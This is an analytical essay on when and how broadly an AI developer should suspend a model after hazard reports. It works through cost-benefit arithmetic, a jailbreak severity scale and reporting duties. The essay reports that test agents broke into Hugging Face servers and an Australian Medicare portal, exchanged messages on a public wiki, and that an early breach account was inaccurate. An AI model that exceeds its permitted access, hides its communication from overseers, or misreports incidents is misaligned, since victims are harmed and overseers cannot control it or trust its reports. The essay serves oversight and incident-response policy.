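Knowledge of how to exploit a fault does spread, and faster than a virus. A trick posted online can reach every continent within minutes, so a 3 km circle would not contain it. Restricting Wren in one country would work only if the danger depended on something local, such as a language or a connection to that country's hospitals.

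Suspending a model can be reversed, unlike culling a herd, and this difference favours early action more than any other. The Brussels Times describes farmers losing herds that their families had built up over generations, and compensation can't bring back the breeding. The British cull of 2001 would have been far less contentious if officials had been able to hold healthy herds for a month and then return them to their farmers. A suspended model can return to service if the alarm proves false, although its operators have to do without it in the meantime.

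## How broad should a withdrawal be?

A suspension is easier to undo than a cull, but it still does more harm as it reaches more operators. After a worrying report about Wren, Arden could block one kind of request, one group of customers or the whole model. In June 2026, the US order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Officials never published the evidence behind the order. Some security experts called this reckless, while others think governments need this kind of power and should learn to use it better.

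### The case for acting narrowly

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argues that switching off the models made nobody safer, partly because attackers could get similar abilities elsewhere. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Chinese developers released strong downloadable models at around the time of the order. Krikorian accepts that the models' hacking abilities are real and that the order may have gained some time.

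The test results are weaker support than they look, because ten attempts are too few to rank two models and Mythos Preview came before Mythos 5, which the order covered.

Krikorian also argues that the shutdown hurt defenders. In a single release, the Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview. Security experts led by Alex Stamos also protested in June that the order took tools from defenders without removing the risk. But by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, and maintainers had patched only 97. As Krikorian says, the scarce resource is people to sort and fix the flaws. With about 1,500 still unpatched, many defenders could have kept busy for 18 days without finding any more, though some would have missed the model's help in fixing them.

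Krikorian's strongest complaint is about procedure. The government published no technical finding and no threshold that the models had crossed, and it offered no independent review. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to patch the bypass, while Anthropic said officials had given it only a verbal account of a minor one. Outsiders could not tell who was right. Krikorian wants any future order to come with a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest it and independent checks. None of this has to delay an emergency order, because officials could write a page of reasons the same evening and have outside experts review it within days.

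### The case for acting quickly

Leicht and Phillips-Robins both work at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), they expect that government officials who haven't prepared will either overreact to the next dangerous model or have to accept it.

They think Mythos was a fairly easy case. Companies such as Mozilla had private access to it and could patch their software before attackers found the flaws, so a few weeks' warning may have been enough. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to prepare, and nobody can take back published weights. Officials who wait for thorough tests of a model that helps people make biological weapons may lose their chance to act.

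This argument supports being able to act early, but not acting as widely as the government did in June. Leicht and Phillips-Robins criticise the June process as arbitrary and want officials to prepare "surgical interventions" instead.

OpenAI's experience gives better evidence that waiting can be dangerous. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about AI agents the company was testing. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI did pause the tests in early July, made repairs and restarted them. But the company now accepts that it should have responded earlier to some warning signs.

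OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out a new rule for the most severe alerts: staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. That is sensible for an internal test, where a needless pause delays some researchers by an afternoon. If the same rule applied to Wren, the hospital company Calder could lose a medication tool every time an alert was hard to interpret.

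### Two breaches by models that were not on sale

Anthropic said in June that nobody had shown it a harmful result from a jailbreak of Fable 5. The Hugging Face intrusion in July did cause harm: OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI still did not withdraw any public product, and its statements about the models explain why.

An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) described it as a prototype never intended for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part, but in a test version without the usual safeguards.

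In June an OpenAI agent had also broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said the agent ran on an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

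| Model | Part in the breaches | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Most of the Hugging Face intrusion | Shut it down, encrypted the weights and restricted access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, test version | A smaller part in the same intrusion | Stopped the test |
| GPT-5.6, commercial version | None reported | Kept it in service |
| Experimental internal model | The Medicare portal breach | Had never put it on sale |

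OpenAI also stopped work on derivatives of the research model. Although all of this was on its own systems, the company found another version from the same family on July 29, six days after reporting that the rest had been shut down. It also paused some training of models it intended to release, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that it delayed its next model, Astra.

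OpenAI later repeated the cybersecurity test with ordinary safeguards, namely ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. The tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. That supports the decision to keep GPT-5.6 on sale, although OpenAI was testing its own product. The result may not apply to companies that use the model through the API and write their own instructions.

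Withdrawing GPT-5.6 from customers would not have stopped either breach, since both came from tests inside OpenAI. Leicht and Phillips-Robins similarly warn that rules about public release can fail to cover risks from a company's internal use. In June, US officials held back OpenAI's latest model until the end of the month over fears about hacking, but the research model was running inside the company throughout.

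A withdrawal should cover everything that shares the cause of the danger. In July, that meant a research model, its derivatives and a kind of test. If the fault had been in weights that the commercial GPT-5.6 also used, and the safeguards had not contained it, OpenAI would have needed to withdraw much more.

### Rating a bypass

Anthropic and other companies are drafting a scale for jailbreaks with four criteria. The first two cover what an attacker gains, and the other two cover how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble.

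| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even an expert's work |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

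Anthropic published an early draft of the scale after Fable 5 returned to service. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it is called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale and runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The scale is still an industry proposal and would not by itself require a government to consult the score before ordering a shutdown.

A combined score could hide the most serious cases. Suppose Arden applied the four criteria to the phrasing that makes Wren explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The phrasing gives an attacker a lot of help and works on the first try, but it helps with only one task, and only one tester knows it. An average would put it in the middle of the scale, although it may be the worst fault Arden ever finds. For dangers this severe, a high capability gain should trigger an urgent response, whatever the other scores.

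The scale also covers only jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model. Nobody tricked the models that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, so the scale doesn't cover either breach. The draft covers cyberattacks but not biology.

Software security has faced similar problems for two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with three existing systems. CVSS rates how severe a software flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use it, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Anthropic's criteria mostly rate severity, as CVSS does. They barely cover how many people are trying to use a jailbreak, and they leave out what operators would lose in a withdrawal.

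The only response Anthropic has promised is to start putting preliminary protections in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. The promise takes effect very late, though Anthropic could act sooner than it has promised. OpenAI's 30-minute rule doesn't require any confirmation.

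### When is a suspension worth its cost?

Arden can compare the harm a suspension would prevent with what it would cost. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, H the harm that a suspension would avert if it is, and C the operators' losses over the same period. A full suspension is worth its cost when:

p × H > C

Suppose a tester reports a trick that makes Wren help attackers break into company networks. If the report is right, attackers will use Wren to do €40 million of damage a day. Wren's operators would lose €3 million for each day without it. A full suspension is better than doing nothing if the report has more than a 7.5% chance of being right (3 ÷ 40).

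Arden could instead block only requests about computer security. Suppose this averts 80% of the damage, or €32 million a day, and costs operators €300,000 a day. The block is worth its cost if p is above about 0.9% (0.3 ÷ 32). Going from the block to a full suspension would avert another €8 million a day and cost another €2.7 million, so it makes sense only if p is above about 34%.

| Chance that the hazard is real | Net daily benefit of the block | Net daily benefit of full suspension | Best choice |
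|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −€0.14 million | −€2.8 million | Leave Wren running |
| 5% | €1.3 million | −€1.0 million | Block |
| 20% | €6.1 million | €5.0 million | Block |
| 50% | €15.7 million | €17.0 million | Full suspension |

At 20%, a full suspension is better than doing nothing but worse than the block. An official who considered only full suspension and doing nothing would switch Wren off unnecessarily.

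The result depends heavily on how much harm the suspension averts. If attackers could do 90% of the damage with other models, suspending Wren would avert only €4 million a day, and would be worth it only if p were above 75%. If losing Wren also made defenders miss attacks that cost €2 million a day, the total cost would be €5 million a day, and a suspension would not be worth it even if the hazard were certain. Stamos and the other security experts made essentially this argument about Fable 5.

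In the virus case, if leaving Wren on for a day has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a €100 billion disaster, the expected harm is €10 million, more than three times what operators would lose. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected harm is only €1 million. Nobody could tell these two probabilities apart on the first evening, so Arden's decision has to be based partly on which mistake it could correct later, since it can switch Wren back on but can't undo an epidemic.

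Blocking some requests can also hurt defenders, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help it investigate the July intrusion. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. Arden could approve defenders in advance, so a block on security questions doesn't stop them from investigating an attack. Defenders should still have a second model. NVIDIA and 36 other companies formed an alliance after the intrusion, partly to help defenders avoid "single points of failure", according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*.

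### How a quick return changes the answer

Suppose Arden needs one day to test the report about network attacks. It can suspend Wren during the test, or wait and suspend it only if the test confirms the hazard.

If the hazard is real, suspending at once averts €40 million of damage and costs operators €3 million, a gain of €37 million. If the alarm is false, operators lose €3 million for every day until Wren returns. Suspending at once is the better choice when:

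37 × p > (losses from a false alarm) × (1 − p)

If Wren can return the next day, a false alarm costs €3 million, and p has to be above 7.5%. If the return takes 18 days, as it did for Fable 5, a false alarm costs €54 million, and p has to be above 59%.

| Action during the test | Chance needed if Arden can reverse it in 1 day | Chance needed if reversal takes 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| Block security requests | 0.9% | 15% |
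| Suspend Wren completely | 7.5% | 59% |

A full suspension that Arden can end the next day therefore needs less evidence than a block that lasts 18 days. The calculation slightly underestimates the cost of a short suspension, because some operators will have started moving to another model and won't recover the money they spent doing so. It also underestimates the cost of a long suspension, probably by more.

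Arden's emergency plan could end suspensions after 72 hours unless tests support the report. In the virus case, where a wrong restart could be catastrophic, the plan should keep the dangerous requests blocked until the tests are finished.

### Would people report less?

The June order followed a report by Amazon's researchers. Others who find a fault may now wonder whether reporting it will take a useful product offline. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that executives who discover dangerous biological abilities in their next model might hesitate to tell the government, leaving it less time to prepare.

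The Australian case shows how slow reporting can be, but it doesn't show that fear of a shutdown caused the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12 and emailed the responsible agency on September 10. OpenAI said it had spent the time checking the facts. The government then set up a task force. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that the task force would consider whether anyone had committed a crime. A company watching this might keep quiet about its own breach, or it might report sooner, since the prime minister complained mainly about the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice.

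Some evidence suggests that publicity can encourage disclosure. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. But these are only the cases that companies chose to reveal. Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki to exchange messages. According to Fortune (2026), the activity stopped soon after visits linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that the company had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI responded that it had thought the incident was similar to others it had already shared. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company admitting that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour.

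A legal duty to report would give companies less discretion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company would support such a duty, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The duty would need a short deadline, and regulators would have to accept that early reports contain mistakes. OpenAI first told the Australian agency by email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but later publicly listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. A regulator could require corrections without punishing an honest error in the first report.

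Someone also has to read the reports promptly. OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email. If Wren were helping someone attack a hospital, reporting it on time would be useless until someone read the email.

Outside researchers don't lose sales when a model goes offline, but they may hesitate to report a fault if they or their clients depend on the model. A rival of Arden's might exaggerate a fault to get Wren shut down. Both problems become smaller if a report triggers an urgent test instead of an automatic suspension. Researchers could send their evidence to Arden and an independent testing body at the same time, so that Arden can start on a repair but can't hide the finding.

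### Who should bear the losses?

Operators currently bear most of the cost of a withdrawal, because suppliers' contracts commonly limit what operators can claim. Officials who order a suspension don't pay for it either, so they have little reason to keep it narrow or short.

Developers can have the opposite problem. Suppose Wren is causing €40 million in damage a day, and Arden expects to pay victims only 2% of that, or €800,000. If suspending Wren would lose Arden €1 million a day in sales, Arden would save money by leaving it on, even if it knew the hazard was real. Making Arden liable for more of the damage, particularly damage that occurs after it receives a credible warning, would correct this.

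When the fault is real, Arden should at least refund operators' fees. When a government orders a suspension that proves unnecessary, it has a stronger duty to contribute. It could pay nothing for the first three days and half of operators' documented losses after that. For a false alarm that lasted 18 days and cost operators €3 million a day, the government would pay €22.5 million. Officials could test the report for three days without worrying about compensation, and would then have a good reason to finish quickly. Operators would still bear more than half the losses, so they would have a reason to keep a fallback ready.

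But officials might then end a justified suspension early to save money. An independent testing body should therefore decide whether the hazard is real, and the money should come from a budget controlled by neither that body nor the officials who ordered the suspension.
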